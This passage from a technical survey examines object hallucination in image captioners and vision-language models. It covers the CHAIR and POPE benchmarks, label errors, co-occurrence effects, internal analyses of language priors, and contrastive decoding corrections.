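To determine which objects are in an image, CHAIR needs both COCO's object annotations and its human-written captions. The annotators labelled dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call tables, and caption writers leave out many objects. Rohrbach and colleagues found that with either source alone, CHAIR counts correct words as hallucinations. Objects outside COCO's 80 categories do not affect the score, so a caption can mention a window or lamp that isn't there without penalty.

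### How often captioners named absent objects

Rohrbach and colleagues compared captioners that differed mainly in how they received the image. FC gets one summary of the image before the first word, as *Show and Tell* did, while LRCN gets a summary at every word. Att2In and TopDown can weight different parts of a grid of image features. TopDown is the Up-Down captioner from the previous section with this grid in place of detected regions. The comparison also included the version with regions. The table gives CHAIRs, the percentage of captions that named an absent object.

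| Captioner | Standard test | Standard test, after training on CIDEr | Robust-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 17.7 | 17.7 | Not tested |
| FC | 15.4 | 14.4 | 21.3 |
| Att2In | 10.8 | 12.2 | 14.1 |
| TopDown | 8.4 | 13.6 | 11.3 |
| TopDown with detected regions | 8.3 | 10.4 | Not tested |
| Neural Baby Talk | 7.4 | Not tested | 6.2 |

After ordinary training, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions on the standard test named an absent object, depending on the model. Models that could attend to separate parts of the image did best. LRCN did worse than FC even though it received the image more often, consistent with a 2014 finding by Vinyals and colleagues.

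On robust-COCO, TopDown rose from 8.4% to 11.3%, and FC and Att2In also rose. Neural Baby Talk fell to 6.2%, but its object detector had seen the test images during training, so Rohrbach and colleagues do not treat its score as a fair comparison. The other three may again have risen partly because the two test sets contain different photographs.

A second experiment avoids that problem. TopDown was trained on the data Hendricks and colleagues had prepared for novel objects, then captioned the standard test images. Its score rose from 8.4% to 12.1% on the same photographs, so the change in training must have caused the increase. However, a model that has never learned "zebra" will often call the animal something else, whether or not it relies on object pairings.

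### What came before the invented object

The invented objects were usually plausible. Furniture made up 20% to 50% of them, depending on the model, and the dining table was the most common for nearly every captioner. It often followed "sitting" or "top", as in "a pile of luggage sitting on top of a table". "Sink" often followed "kitchen", and "bed" followed "laying". Objects in the picture triggered other errors. Captioners mentioned laptops when describing pictures of cats, and chairs when describing pictures of dogs. A few errors did not fit the scene, such as a bed in a bathroom. Rohrbach and colleagues picked out these patterns afterwards and do not report how many pictures of cats produced no laptop.

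The invented objects also came late, at the sixth word on average in captions of about nine words. Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that earlier words had triggered them. The position alone is weak evidence, because English captions tend to put furniture last anyway ("a cat sitting on a bed"). *HaloProbe* (2026) compares hallucinated and correct objects in the longer descriptions that VLMs write, and finds that the hallucinated ones come later. It also reports that real objects are more likely to be mentioned again, and that accounting for repeated mentions removes most of the apparent difference in how much the model attends to the image for real and invented objects.

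A better test of whether one word triggers another is to change the word and keep the picture the same. Rohrbach and colleagues did this by running TopDown a second time with the probability of every absent object set close to zero. The two captions were identical until the first hallucinated word, after which the remaining words differed 47.3% of the time. Some of the changes were further hallucinations, such as a chair after a hallucinated cat or a frisbee after a hallucinated dog. Because the picture was the same in both runs, the decoder must have been responding to its own earlier mistake.

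### Errors from the words and errors from the picture

To find out where hallucinations came from, Rohrbach and colleagues trained two simpler models. One was a classifier that predicted the 80 objects from the image features alone. The other was an LSTM that predicted the next word from the preceding words alone, with no image. They then scored each object word w that a captioner produced:

image consistency = P(w | I)

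language consistency = 1 / (rank of w among the LSTM's predictions)

One captioner wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for a picture with no fork. The LSTM's first choice for the last word was "fork", so the language consistency is 1. The classifier's main predictions were bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, so the error seems to have come from the caption's earlier words rather than the image.

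They applied the scores to a series of TopDown models with more and more parts removed. The complete model named an absent object in 10.8% of captions. Averaging the image grid instead of weighting its parts raised that to 14.2%. Replacing the grid with a single summary of the image raised it to 25.7%, and it stayed between 23% and 26% as they simplified the decoder further. Most of the benefit of attention therefore came from having features for separate parts of the image. Errors agreed with the classifier in the versions that hallucinated least and with the LSTM in those that hallucinated most. On robust-COCO, agreement with the classifier fell while agreement with the LSTM stayed about the same.

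Early in training, FC's errors resembled the LSTM's, but later they resembled the classifier's, which suggests that FC learned to write fluent captions before it learned to use the picture.

This is good evidence that a captioner relies on its language prior when image information is weak. But image-consistent errors could also come from the shortcut, since the classifier learned from the same photographs and may have learned to predict a surfboard from sand and sea.

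### Why training on CIDEr could raise hallucination

The second training stage, which rewards high CIDEr scores, raised TopDown's CIDEr from 107.6 to 117.2, but the share of its captions that named an absent object rose from 8.4% to 13.6%. This share also rose for the other two attention models, but not for LRCN or FC.

Rohrbach and colleagues suspect that CIDEr penalises hallucination too little. A caption with enough of the right words can score well despite a wrong one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adding "holding a surfboard" to a beach caption raises CIDEr by 0.5 when the surfboard is there and lowers it by 0.1 when it is not. Adding the phrase raises the expected score whenever the chance of a surfboard is above one in six (0.1/0.6). A model trained to maximise the score should therefore mention surfboards on weak evidence, and how often they appear on beaches may be enough.

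A caption's CIDEr score correlated only weakly with its freedom from hallucination, at 0.19 to 0.26 in the three models tested. Training with CIDEr as the reward also made the Transformer of Pantazopoulos and colleagues worse at naming withheld pairs, so this reward can increase both hallucination and errors on unseen combinations.

Rewarding one captioner for fooling a second network, which learned to tell machine captions from human ones, had the opposite effect. The share of captions with hallucinated objects fell from 10.7% to 8.2%, while CIDEr fell from 100.4 to 79.3. People rarely mention absent objects, so an invented object probably helps the second network spot a machine caption. When crowd workers rated captions for 500 images, their ratings correlated better with CIDEr and CHAIR combined (0.32) than with CIDEr alone (0.28).

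### From captions to yes-or-no questions

VLMs write longer descriptions than these captioners did, which makes CHAIR harder to interpret. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) tested five early VLMs with two similar prompts. When asked to "generate a short caption", MiniGPT-4 wrote 25 words on average and named an absent object in 9.5% of its captions. When asked to "provide a brief description", it wrote 116 words on average and named an absent object in 31.5% of them.

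Part of that increase comes from naming more objects. If each object a model names has a 5% chance of being absent, independently of the others, a caption with three objects contains a hallucination 14% of the time and one with ten objects 40% of the time. But CHAIRi, the fraction of named objects that are absent, often rose too. For LLaVA, another early VLM, it went from 10.5% to 18.8%, so the extra objects were also more likely to be absent.

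Li and colleagues therefore proposed POPE, the Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation, which asks about one object at a time: "Is there a car in the image?" It uses 500 COCO images with six questions each. Three questions concern objects that are present and three concern objects that are absent. The absent objects come from one of three settings:

- **Random:** any objects that are not in the image.
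- **Popular:** the objects that are most common in the whole dataset but missing from this image.
- **Adversarial:** the missing objects that appear most often with the objects in this image.

For a beach photograph with a person in it, a question in the adversarial setting might be about a surfboard that isn't there. The questions about present objects are the same in all three settings, so any difference in results comes from the questions about absent objects. A model that answers from the picture alone should do about equally well in each setting. The increase in wrong "yes" answers from the random to the adversarial setting therefore measures how much the model relies on the shortcut.

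Li and colleagues report accuracy and the overall share of "yes" answers, but the error rate on absent objects can be calculated from their results. Half of the questions concern present objects, so this error rate is twice the overall share of "yes" answers minus the share of "yes" answers for present objects. For InstructBLIP, the best of the five models, that gives 2 × 55.2 − 93.9 = 16.5% in the random setting. The rate is 31.2% in the popular setting and 44.6% in the adversarial setting.

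### Popular objects and usual companions

Only part of that 28-point increase comes from pairings. Adversarial questions are based on raw co-occurrence counts, and a very common object such as a person appears often with almost everything. Popular questions use common objects regardless of what else is in the picture, so the increase from popular to adversarial questions is a closer measure of the effect of pairing. It accounts for 13 of the 28 points for InstructBLIP, but only 4 of 23 for MiniGPT-4.

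The same problem affects another analysis by Li and colleagues, who examined which absent objects four VLMs added to their descriptions of images containing a dining table. Between 56% and 66% of the additions were among the ten objects that appear most often with dining tables. An even spread over COCO's other 79 categories would have given about 13%. But across all images, the ten most common objects in COCO made up 42% to 55% of the additions, and several of those presumably also appear often with dining tables. PMI would better separate the effect of co-occurrence from that of overall frequency, because it divides by how common each object is.

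*ReactBench* (2026) asks about objects deleted from images. It chooses object pairs by conditional probability, the share of images with object A that also contain object B. It keeps a pair if this share is high in either direction, so a rare object that almost always appears with a common one qualifies. This method includes some pairs that raw counts would miss, though it still favours common objects.

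Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, measured co-occurrence in captions. They had MiniGPT-4 describe 5,000 COCO images and gave each description a score:

CoScore = sum over absent objects a, and over every other named object b, of |S(a) ∩ S(b)| / (|S(a)| + |S(b)|)

Here S(a) is the set of descriptions that mention a, and the bars denote the size of a set. With the counts from the invented dataset of 10,000 images, a hallucinated couch next to a real dog would add 120/900, or 0.13, to the score, while a hallucinated skateboard would add only 3/800, or 0.004. Descriptions with hallucinations had higher scores than those without, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence contributes to hallucination.

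The comparison alone cannot support that conclusion. The formula sums only over absent objects, so a description that names none scores zero, even if the objects it names often appear together. A fairer comparison would test whether absent objects fit the rest of the description better than correctly named ones do.

They also offer a theorem that reducing co-occurrence in the training data lowers the error rate, but the last step of the proof is wrong. If ρ is the share of training examples that contain both objects, a is a measure of how clear the visual signal is, d is the number of features and N is the number of examples, their expression for the error simplifies to

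Φ(−a / √(a + 2d/(Nρ)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A larger ρ makes the fraction larger, so the error goes down. The proof needs it to go up.

Their experiment with LURE, a model that corrects finished descriptions, is more informative. To train it, they had GPT-3.5 add objects that usually belong in a scene to accurate descriptions, and LURE learned to restore the originals. It also learned to reconsider objects that were uncertain or mentioned late in the description. LURE reduced the share of MiniGPT-4's descriptions with an absent object from 26.8% to 19.7%, or to 22.6% when trained without the added objects. CHAIRi was 4.9% either way, so training with the added objects seems to have helped, but not by much.

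### Wrong labels

Some of the "hallucinations" that POPE counts are correct answers, because COCO's annotators missed objects such as people in the background, chairs behind a tennis player and a strip of carrot in a coleslaw. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people recheck every question for the 500 images. Among questions whose official answer was "no", the object was present in 0.3% of cases in the random setting, 2.6% in the popular setting and 2.2% in the adversarial setting. A further 1.3%, 4.4% and 7.3% were ambiguous. An object that usually belongs in a scene is more likely to be present but unlabeled, so these labeling errors exaggerate the difference between the settings.

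The questions about present objects had more errors, with 9.3% labelled wrongly and 13.8% ambiguous. Most of the wrong labels named a similar or related object, such as a motorcycle instead of a scooter. Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous questions. The table gives the rate of wrong "yes" answers about absent objects before and after these changes, calculated from their counts for three VLMs and from the 2023 results for two older ones.

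| Model | Labels | Random | Popular | Adversarial | Adversarial minus random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | Original | 27.0% | 45.8% | 50.1% | 23.1 points |
| InstructBLIP | Original | 16.5% | 31.2% | 44.6% | 28.1 points |
| InternVL2.5-26B | Original | 4.0% | 15.3% | 24.1% | 20.1 points |
| InternVL2.5-26B | Corrected | 6.9% | 14.1% | 21.2% | 14.3 points |
| Ovis2-8B | Original | 1.5% | 4.9% | 8.8% | 7.3 points |
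| Ovis2-8B | Corrected | 2.8% | 4.8% | 7.6% | 4.8 points |
| InternVL2.5-78B | Original | 0.8% | 4.5% | 7.5% | 6.7 points |
| InternVL2.5-78B | Corrected | 2.0% | 4.0% | 5.7% | 3.6 points |

The gap shrinks by between a quarter and a half. The error rate in the random setting rises because the labels of about 140 questions about look-alikes, such as the scooter, changed from "yes" to "no". These questions appear in all three settings, so they make the random setting harder without making it a test of object pairings. Some later studies use the new labels. *Mask What Matters* (2026), for example, uses them for the COCO part of POPE. POPE now has 27,000 questions across three image collections.

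### Models that answer "yes" too often

A model can also fail POPE because it answers "yes" to nearly everything. The first version of LLaVA answered "yes" to 95% of random questions and 99% of adversarial ones, and MultiModal-GPT, another of the five early models, answered "yes" to practically all of both. Half of the correct answers are "yes", so a model that never answers "no" gets an accuracy of 50% and an F1 score, the main POPE metric, of 66.7%. LLaVA's F1 in the random setting was 68.7%, which is almost no evidence that it recognized the objects in the images.

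Comparing the settings removes some of this bias, because a general tendency to answer "yes" affects all three. The comparison doesn't work well when error rates are near their limits. LLaVA was already wrong on 91% of the random questions about absent objects, so its error rate could not rise much further. A model can also lower its error rate on absent objects by answering "yes" less often, but it then denies more objects that are present. InternVL2.5-78B has a much lower error rate than the 26B version on adversarial questions, but with the corrected labels it also misses 6.7% of the present objects, against 1.1% for the smaller model. A lower hallucination rate on POPE may therefore reflect fewer "yes" answers overall as well as better use of the image.

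### Answering a question and writing a caption

A POPE question mentions the object, whereas a model writing a caption has to bring it up unprompted. Li and colleagues checked whether models' answers agree with their captions. InstructBLIP answered "no" about 1,303 objects, none of which appeared in its captions. It named 664 objects in its captions and answered "yes" about all of them. MiniGPT-4 was nearly as consistent. Of the 1,445 objects it answered "no" about, 5 appeared in its captions, and it answered "yes" about 961 of the 1,034 objects it named in captions.

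These checks leave out the most important case here, in which a model affirms an absent object when asked but would never have mentioned it in a caption. This seems to happen often. InstructBLIP wrongly affirmed 44.6% of the absent objects in the adversarial setting, yet fewer than 4% of its captions, which averaged about eight words, named an absent object. POPE can show that a model is susceptible to a pairing, but CHAIR better indicates how often the pairing ends up in a caption. The best evidence would come from running both tests on the same model and images, with captions long enough to mention the expected objects.

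### Where recent models stand

Many models now score close to the maximum on POPE. Neuhaus and Hein found that, with the corrected labels, many models released by early 2025 were right more than 90% of the time on both present and absent objects. Near-perfect accuracy on ordinary photographs doesn't show that a model will notice when an expected object is missing, because in those photographs the object is usually there.

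Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, took POPE questions whose correct answer was "yes" and blacked out the object in the picture. When they blacked out only the object's pixels, Qwen3-VL-32B still answered "yes" 90% of the time, compared with 96% before. That result is hard to interpret because the black patch keeps the outline of the object, such as a baseball glove. When they blacked out the whole rectangle around the object, the figure fell to 74%.

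Replacing the object with an unrelated one is a better test. Qwen3-VL-32B still answered "yes" in 35% of these pictures, InternVL3-8B in 37% and Gemma 3 12B in 50%. Some of these answers may be correct, since a room with several chairs still has a chair after one is replaced. With no picture, the models showed little preference for "yes" over "no", so the question alone does not explain the answers, and the models were probably relying on the rest of the scene. The effect may also occur in free descriptions. On AMBER, which scores such descriptions, blurring or partly covering the images increased hallucination only slightly, though these changes did not target particular objects.

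*When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) tested a model on images that contain a dining table but lack what usually appears with one, such as people, cups and bottles, and the model often named them anyway. *NoLan* (2026) found that the vision encoder in LLaVA-1.5, an older VLM, could detect whether an object was present in cases that the full model got wrong.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models in *DO-Bench*. They generated 124 scenes, each containing one object that is unusual there, then edited each scene to remove an object that normally belongs in it. A model has to say that the first object is present and the second is absent. Three of the four versions of each question include a statement that puts pressure on the model. For the unusual object, the statement denies that it is in the image, beginning with "I suspect", "I believe" or "I am certain". Additional questions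 show the unusual object close up to test whether the model can recognise it at all.

The PriorRobust score measures how well a model resists these statements. It is 100 minus the average error rate over the four versions, with the present and absent objects weighted equally. Gemini 3 Flash scored 91.5, GPT-5.2 84.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 81.5. The best open models, InternVL2.5-8B and InternVL2.5-78B, scored 65.7 and 63.8, and LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 21.8. Newer models have since replaced the top three.

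PriorRobust measures the co-occurrence shortcut only indirectly. Its "prior" is a statement in the prompt, so a low score may mean that the model defers to what the user says. The version without a statement is the closest to POPE's adversarial questions, but the score averages it with the other three versions.

The strongest models also err in different directions. GPT-5.2's "yes" answers were right 97.6% of the time, but it denied about a fifth of the objects that were present, on average over all the questions about them. Gemini 3 Flash denied fewer than 8%, but about 9% of its "yes" answers were wrong. The prompts that deny the unusual object inflate the rate of false denials, so the figures do not show how often either model would miss such an object unprompted. They are compatible with *Two Causes, Not One* (2025), which argues that the two errors arise separately: frequent pairings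 in the training data lead a model to invent objects, while it omits objects that it has identified but cannot express with confidence.

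## How the language model's expectations override the image

VLMs are more likely to say that an absent object is present if it usually appears in that kind of scene. One explanation is that the vision encoder works correctly, but expectations that the language model learned from text outweigh the encoder's output. If so, the VLM already has the information it needs, and changing how it picks words could prevent many hallucinations without retraining. Several research groups have looked for such an override inside VLMs, and others have built correction methods that assume it happens.

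### From picture to word

The vision encoder produces one vector for each patch of the picture. After conversion for the language model, these vectors enter it in one sequence with the prompt and the caption so far. The sequence passes through a few dozen layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and an MLP block, which processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model gives every word w a score z(w), called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities:

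p(w) = exp z(w) / sum over all words u of exp z(u)

Both an image patch and an earlier word can raise the logit of "car", and the final score doesn't show which of them did. In *Watch Closely*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested a picture that contained a small car. When they changed the opening words from "In this picture," to "On the road,", the logit of "car" rose sharply. It also rose with a blank image, so the words alone could produce the effect. In three pictures they made with the car at different distances, the logit of "car" fell almost in proportion to the car's area, so the words should matter more when an object is small. These demonstrations used a few images and don't measure how often this happens.

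The picture's influence also tends to weaken as the text gets longer. *NoLan* ran LLaVA-1.5-7B with and without the image and compared the two sets of probabilities at each position. It used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

D(p‖q) = sum over words w of p(w) × log [p(w) / q(w)]

The average in *NoLan* fell unevenly from 1.36 at the first position to 0.42 at the thirteenth. *First Logit Boosting* (2026) reports the same trend and attributes it to the growing distance between the image and the newest words, which weakens attention. Some of the decline would occur anyway, because the average covers all words, not just object names, and many later words only complete a phrase.

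To test object pairings specifically, Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, chose absent objects by pointwise mutual information (PMI) instead of raw co-occurrence counts. For each of 3,000 COCO images, they added up each candidate's PMI with every object in the picture, then asked about the absent candidate with the highest total. For a baseball scene with a bat, a belt and sunglasses, they asked about a baseball cap. Another question presupposed the absent object by asking what logo was on the batter's cap. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

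| Model | Present object | Random absent object | Expected absent object | Question that assumes the expected object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6 | 94.1 | 64.9 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0 | 97.2 | 81.5 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5 | 97.9 | 86.8 | 59.3 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5 | 85.6 | 61.2 | 29.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8 | 91.1 | 54.6 | 6.3 |

The models said that between 13% and 45% of the expected but absent objects were present, though they usually rejected random ones. Questions that assumed the object was there misled them even more often. Detection software and another VLM determined which objects were absent, so some of the caps labeled absent may actually be in the images. Label errors like those in POPE could explain much of the 11-point gap for Qwen2-VL, but they are unlikely to explain the 29-point gap for InternVL3.5.

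### Does the model detect that the object is missing?

*NoLan* tested whether the encoder or the language model was at fault. It ran LLaVA-1.5's CLIP encoder on its own on the random POPE questions about COCO images that the full model had answered wrongly. The test judged whether an object was present from the similarity between CLIP's vector for the image and its vector for the text "A photo of a [object]", and was right 83% of the time. The paper concludes that the encoder can detect objects in the cases where the full model hallucinates.

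The paper's other scores undermine this conclusion. The test had a recall of 98.3% and a precision of 83.7%, which, together with the accuracy, imply that about 82% of the questions concerned objects that were in the picture but that LLaVA-1.5 had said were absent. The other 18% or so concerned hallucinated objects, and the test correctly classified about 15% of those as absent. It classified the object as present in about 96% of all cases, and always answering "present" would have given an accuracy of 82%. The result is therefore very weak evidence that the encoder's features captured the absence of hallucinated objects. CLIP's features can also reflect which objects tend to appear together, which may be one reason the test missed so many.

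Better evidence comes from inside the language model. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) took POPE questions that LLaVA-1.5-7B had answered "yes", some rightly and some wrongly. They trained a simple classifier at each layer to predict from the model's internal state whether the object was present. The classifiers succeeded from layer 8, while the wrong "yes" became readable only at layer 12. The model therefore seems to have had information about the object's absence before the wrong answer formed. But the internal state also reflects the object's name, and POPE's absent objects are often very common, so the classifiers may have relied partly on the name.

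*NoLan* also compared the model's answers with and without the image. The KL divergence between the two averaged 1.20 for correct answers but only 0.46 for wrong ones, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure, was 0.28 for correct answers and 0.11 for wrong ones. For example, a larger version of LLaVA-1.5 gave seven as the number of dwarfs in a picture of Snow White, with or without the image, although the picture showed six. Rohrbach and colleagues' consistency scores had pointed to a similar influence of language in older captioners.

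A small divergence does not prove that the language model overrode good visual evidence. If an object is tiny or blurred, the picture should change the probabilities only a little, and the answer will often be wrong even if the model weighs everything correctly. In addition, most of the wrong answers came from the model denying that an object was present when it was, so the averages describe those errors better than they describe hallucinations.

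### A geometric account

*When Language Overwrites Vision* locates the problem in the image vectors. Attention works by comparing vectors, so image vectors and word vectors have to share a space. The paper argues that training pushes the image vectors too far towards the region that words occupy, and that this buries visual detail. Its analysis has four steps:

1. Collect the word vectors of many captions, and find the directions in which they vary most (principal component analysis). The leading directions are nearly the same for different caption datasets.
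2. Measure how much of each image vector lies along these directions. The share is high in the early and middle layers, and drops when the leading directions are left out.
3. Remove the leading directions from the image vectors.
4. Train classifiers to detect COCO's 80 object categories from the image vectors at each layer. They do better after the removal.

If v is an image vector, m the average word vector and e₁ to e_k the leading directions, the removal in step 3 is

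v_new = v − sum over i from 1 to k of [(v − m) · eᵢ] eᵢ

For the earlier pictures of dining tables without people, cups or bottles, removing the leading directions cut the rate at which the model named these absent objects by more than half on average. On ordinary COCO images, the share of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's descriptions with an absent object (CHAIRs) fell from 35.2% to 29.8%, and the descriptions still covered 67% of the objects present. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, CHAIRs fell from 52.8% to 45.6%, while coverage fell from 77.9% to 75.1%. Removing the directions adds no computing time.

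The account explains why the model has trouble using visual detail, but it explains less well why the model chooses a cup over a surfboard. When the researchers decoded individual patches into words, the unmodified model mostly produced commas, articles and prepositions. After they removed the leading directions, the same patches gave words such as "bench" and "refrigerator". Commas carry no information about what goes with a table, so these directions seem to represent language in general. The object pairings may be stored elsewhere in the model and have more influence when the visual evidence is hard to read. This would fit the dining-table result, where removing the directions had a larger effect than on ordinary images.

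### Which components settle a conflict

Some parts of a VLM favour the image and others favour prior knowledge. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, studied these parts by pairing images of absurd scenes with unfinished sentences. One image shows a wolf howling at the sun, with the sentence "The wolf is howling at the". LLaVA-NeXT-7B gave "moon" a probability of 78% without the image, but with the image it gave "sun" 26% and "moon" 17%.

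Across 436 such examples, LLaVA-NeXT preferred the common-sense word 27% of the time when it had the image, so it followed the image in most cases. However, these images show striking violations of common sense, which are much more conspicuous than a cup missing from a table.

Ortu and colleagues then converted the output of each component into scores for the two competing words. Attention blocks tended to favour the word that matched the picture, while MLP blocks tended to favour the common-sense word, most strongly in the last layers. An attention block consists of many units called heads, and only a few heads strongly favoured either word. At the final position, the 20 heads that most favoured the picture directed 61% of their attention to it, compared with 29% for the 20 heads that most favoured common sense.

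The researchers weakened the first group of heads' attention to the image and strengthened the second group's attention to the text. The model then favored the common-sense word 74% of the time, up from 27%. The opposite change lowered the rate from 27% to 16%. Changing 100 random heads had little effect, so the selected heads do influence whether the model follows the image or common sense.

It is less clear that the picture-favouring heads are involved when a model hallucinates an expected object. Weakening them left accuracy on POPE unchanged, and Ortu and colleagues conclude that the model uses them only when its knowledge conflicts with the image. But POPE's adversarial questions also involve such conflicts, because they ask about objects that are expected but absent. Either different components handle those questions, or the conflicts are too mild to involve these heads.

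### Why low attention is a poor warning sign

*HaloProbe* measured how much LLaVA-1.5-7B attended to the image when naming objects in its descriptions of 5,000 COCO images. On average, attention to the image was higher for correct objects than for hallucinated ones, as we might expect if the model names hallucinated objects without using the picture. But at most positions in the description, attention was at least as high for hallucinated objects as for correct ones.

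This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a difference between two groups shrinks or reverses when each group is divided by a third factor. One factor here is position in the description, because attention to the image falls as the description goes on and hallucinated objects come later. The other is repetition, because attention is higher when the model first mentions an object and hallucinated objects are seldom mentioned again.

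The invented numbers below show how this can happen. For simplicity, every hallucinated object appears only once.

| | Early in the description | Late in the description | Average over all mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, correct object, first mention | 11 | 5 | |
| Attention, correct object, repeated mention | 6 | 3 | |
| Attention, correct object, all mentions | 10 | 4 | 8.8 |
| Attention, hallucinated object | 11 | 5 | 6.2 |
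| Share of correct mentions | 80% | 20% | |
| Share of hallucinated mentions | 20% | 80% | |

Correct objects average 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8, and hallucinated ones 0.2 × 11 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.2. Hallucination therefore appears to be associated with low attention, even though hallucinated objects receive slightly more attention than correct ones at each position. The difference at each position arises because repeated mentions lower the average for correct objects. Among first mentions at the same position, correct and hallucinated objects receive identical attention.

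In the real data, the gap between first mentions also largely disappears. Low average attention to the image is therefore not good evidence that the model ignored the picture for that word, and raising attention to the image everywhere may not fix the cause. *HaloProbe* found that several methods of altering attention made descriptions repetitive or unnatural. Individual attention heads may still carry useful information that averaging hides.

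### Contrasting two sets of scores

Contrastive decoding tries to correct the override while the model writes. The best-known version comes from Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*. Their method, VCD, runs the model twice for every word, once with the picture v and once with a noisy copy v′. If x is the prompt and the words so far, the new score is

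z_new(w) = (1 + α) × z(w | v, x) − α × z(w | v′, x)

with α usually set to 1. The noisy copy is meant to reveal what the model would write from expectation alone. In one example, adding noise to a picture of a black banana lowered the probability of "black" and favoured "yellow" and "green". With noisy pictures, models also hallucinated three common companions of dining tables more often.

The difference between two words' logits is the logarithm of the odds between them. With α = 1, the formula therefore becomes

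new odds = (odds with the picture)² / (odds without it)

In the blurred photograph of a dog on a couch or a skateboard, the earlier words alone favour "couch" by 40 to 1, and adding the picture reduces the odds to 4 to 1. Contrasting the two gives 4²/40 = 0.4, so "skateboard" wins by 2.5 to 1, even though "couch" was the better answer. If the photograph is instead sharp and shows a skateboard, but the model relies too much on expectation and still favours "couch" by 2 to 1, contrasting gives 2²/40 = 0.1, which correctly favours "skateboard" by 10 to 1.

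The correction thus helps a model that gives the prior too much weight, but it can harm one that weights the prior correctly. If the odds given the image already equal the visual evidence times the prior, squaring them and dividing by the prior gives the visual evidence squared times the prior, which keeps the prior but counts the visual evidence twice.

Leng and colleagues recognised that the subtraction could also penalise valid grammar and common sense. They therefore discard every word whose probability given the picture is less than a tenth of the most likely word's. This cutoff also limits what the subtraction can correct. If "couch" has a probability of 80% and "skateboard" 4%, the cutoff excludes "skateboard" before the subtraction can raise its ranking.

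The method in *NoLan* omits the picture in the second run instead of adding noise. It has no such cutoff, and one version adjusts α for every word:

γ = ½ × [D(p_with‖p_without) + D(p_without‖p_with)]

α = 0.8 × [tanh(1/γ) + 1]

When the two distributions are close, γ is small and α approaches its maximum of 1.6, falling towards 0.8 as they move apart. The average divergences reported above give an α of about 1.59 for wrong answers and 1.45 for correct ones, so the adjustment is slight in practice. The simpler version, which keeps α at 1, scored almost as well in most tests.

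### What the corrections gain

The original tests compared these methods with sampling, which draws each word at random according to its probability. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely word, is a stronger baseline. The table shows accuracy for LLaVA-1.5 on the COCO part of POPE.

| Decoding | Random | Popular | Adversarial | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 83.3% | 81.9% | 79.0% | *NoLan* |
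| Sampling with VCD | 87.7% | 85.4% | 80.9% | *NoLan* |
| Sampling with adaptive NoLan | 87.1% | 85.8% | 83.8% | *NoLan* |
| Greedy | 88.7% | 82.7% | 81.1% | Ma and colleagues |
| Greedy with VCD | 88.7% | 87.3% | 81.4% | Ma and colleagues |

With greedy decoding, VCD gains almost nothing on random or adversarial questions, though it does gain on popular ones. Sampling exaggerates its benefit because contrasting makes the most probable answer even more probable. Suppose a model gives the right answer odds of 4 to 1 with the picture and even odds without it. Sampling then picks the wrong answer 20% of the time. Contrasting raises the odds to 16 to 1 and cuts the error rate to about 6%, although the most probable answer is the same as before. Greedy decoding would also avoid these errors without contrasting, because it always picks the most probable answer.

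Adaptive NoLan does better than greedy decoding on popular and adversarial questions, if the two papers' set-ups are comparable. Judging by its precision and recall, wrong "yes" answers about absent objects fell from 14.8% to 9.1% in the adversarial setting and from 6.2% to 2.1% in the random setting. The gap between the two settings fell only from 8.6 to 7.0 points, so most of the improvement was not specific to expected objects.

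On the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B, adaptive NoLan raised accuracy on random questions from 83.7% to 88.6%. The model recognised many more of the objects that were present, but the overall gain hid an increase in hallucination, with wrong "yes" answers about absent objects rising from about 0.5% to 6.4%.

VCD can have a similar effect. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) found that a model answered "yes" to 28% of random COCO questions when shown only the noisy picture, against 39% with the clear one. Subtracting the noisy picture's scores therefore pushed the model towards "yes". Accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6% on these questions, where the model had been answering "yes" too rarely. On adversarial questions about another set of photographs, where it already answered "yes" too often, accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

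Bendre and colleagues directly tested whether VCD targets hallucinations. They paired hallucinated "yes" answers with correct ones and checked which answer in each pair VCD pushed further towards "no". VCD pushed the hallucinated answer further 52.3% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Two related methods did so 64% and 69% of the time, but whether an answer was hallucinated explained less than 3% of the variation in how far they moved it. On average, one of them pushed even hallucinated answers further towards "yes".

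In captions, most of VCD's benefit came from its rule that discards improbable words, because that rule makes sampling behave more like greedy decoding. When Bendre and colleagues kept the rule but replaced VCD's subtraction with random noise of similar size, CHAIR scores stayed the same or improved. This is strong evidence against the usual explanation of VCD, though they did not test NoLan.

Other results support the objection that subtracting the prior removes useful context. *Towards Robust Multimodal Learning in the Open World* (2025) found that contrastive methods did slightly worse than greedy decoding on randomly chosen absent objects, which are easy to reject. *Mitigating Manifold Departure* (2026) reports that VCD lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's POPE scores even where expectation and image agreed. *ClearSight* (2025) reports that the subtraction makes text less coherent. In the captioning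 tests of *When Language Overwrites Vision*, VCD reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's CHAIRs from 35.2% to 33.1%, but the share of present objects that the descriptions covered also fell, from 67% to 61%.

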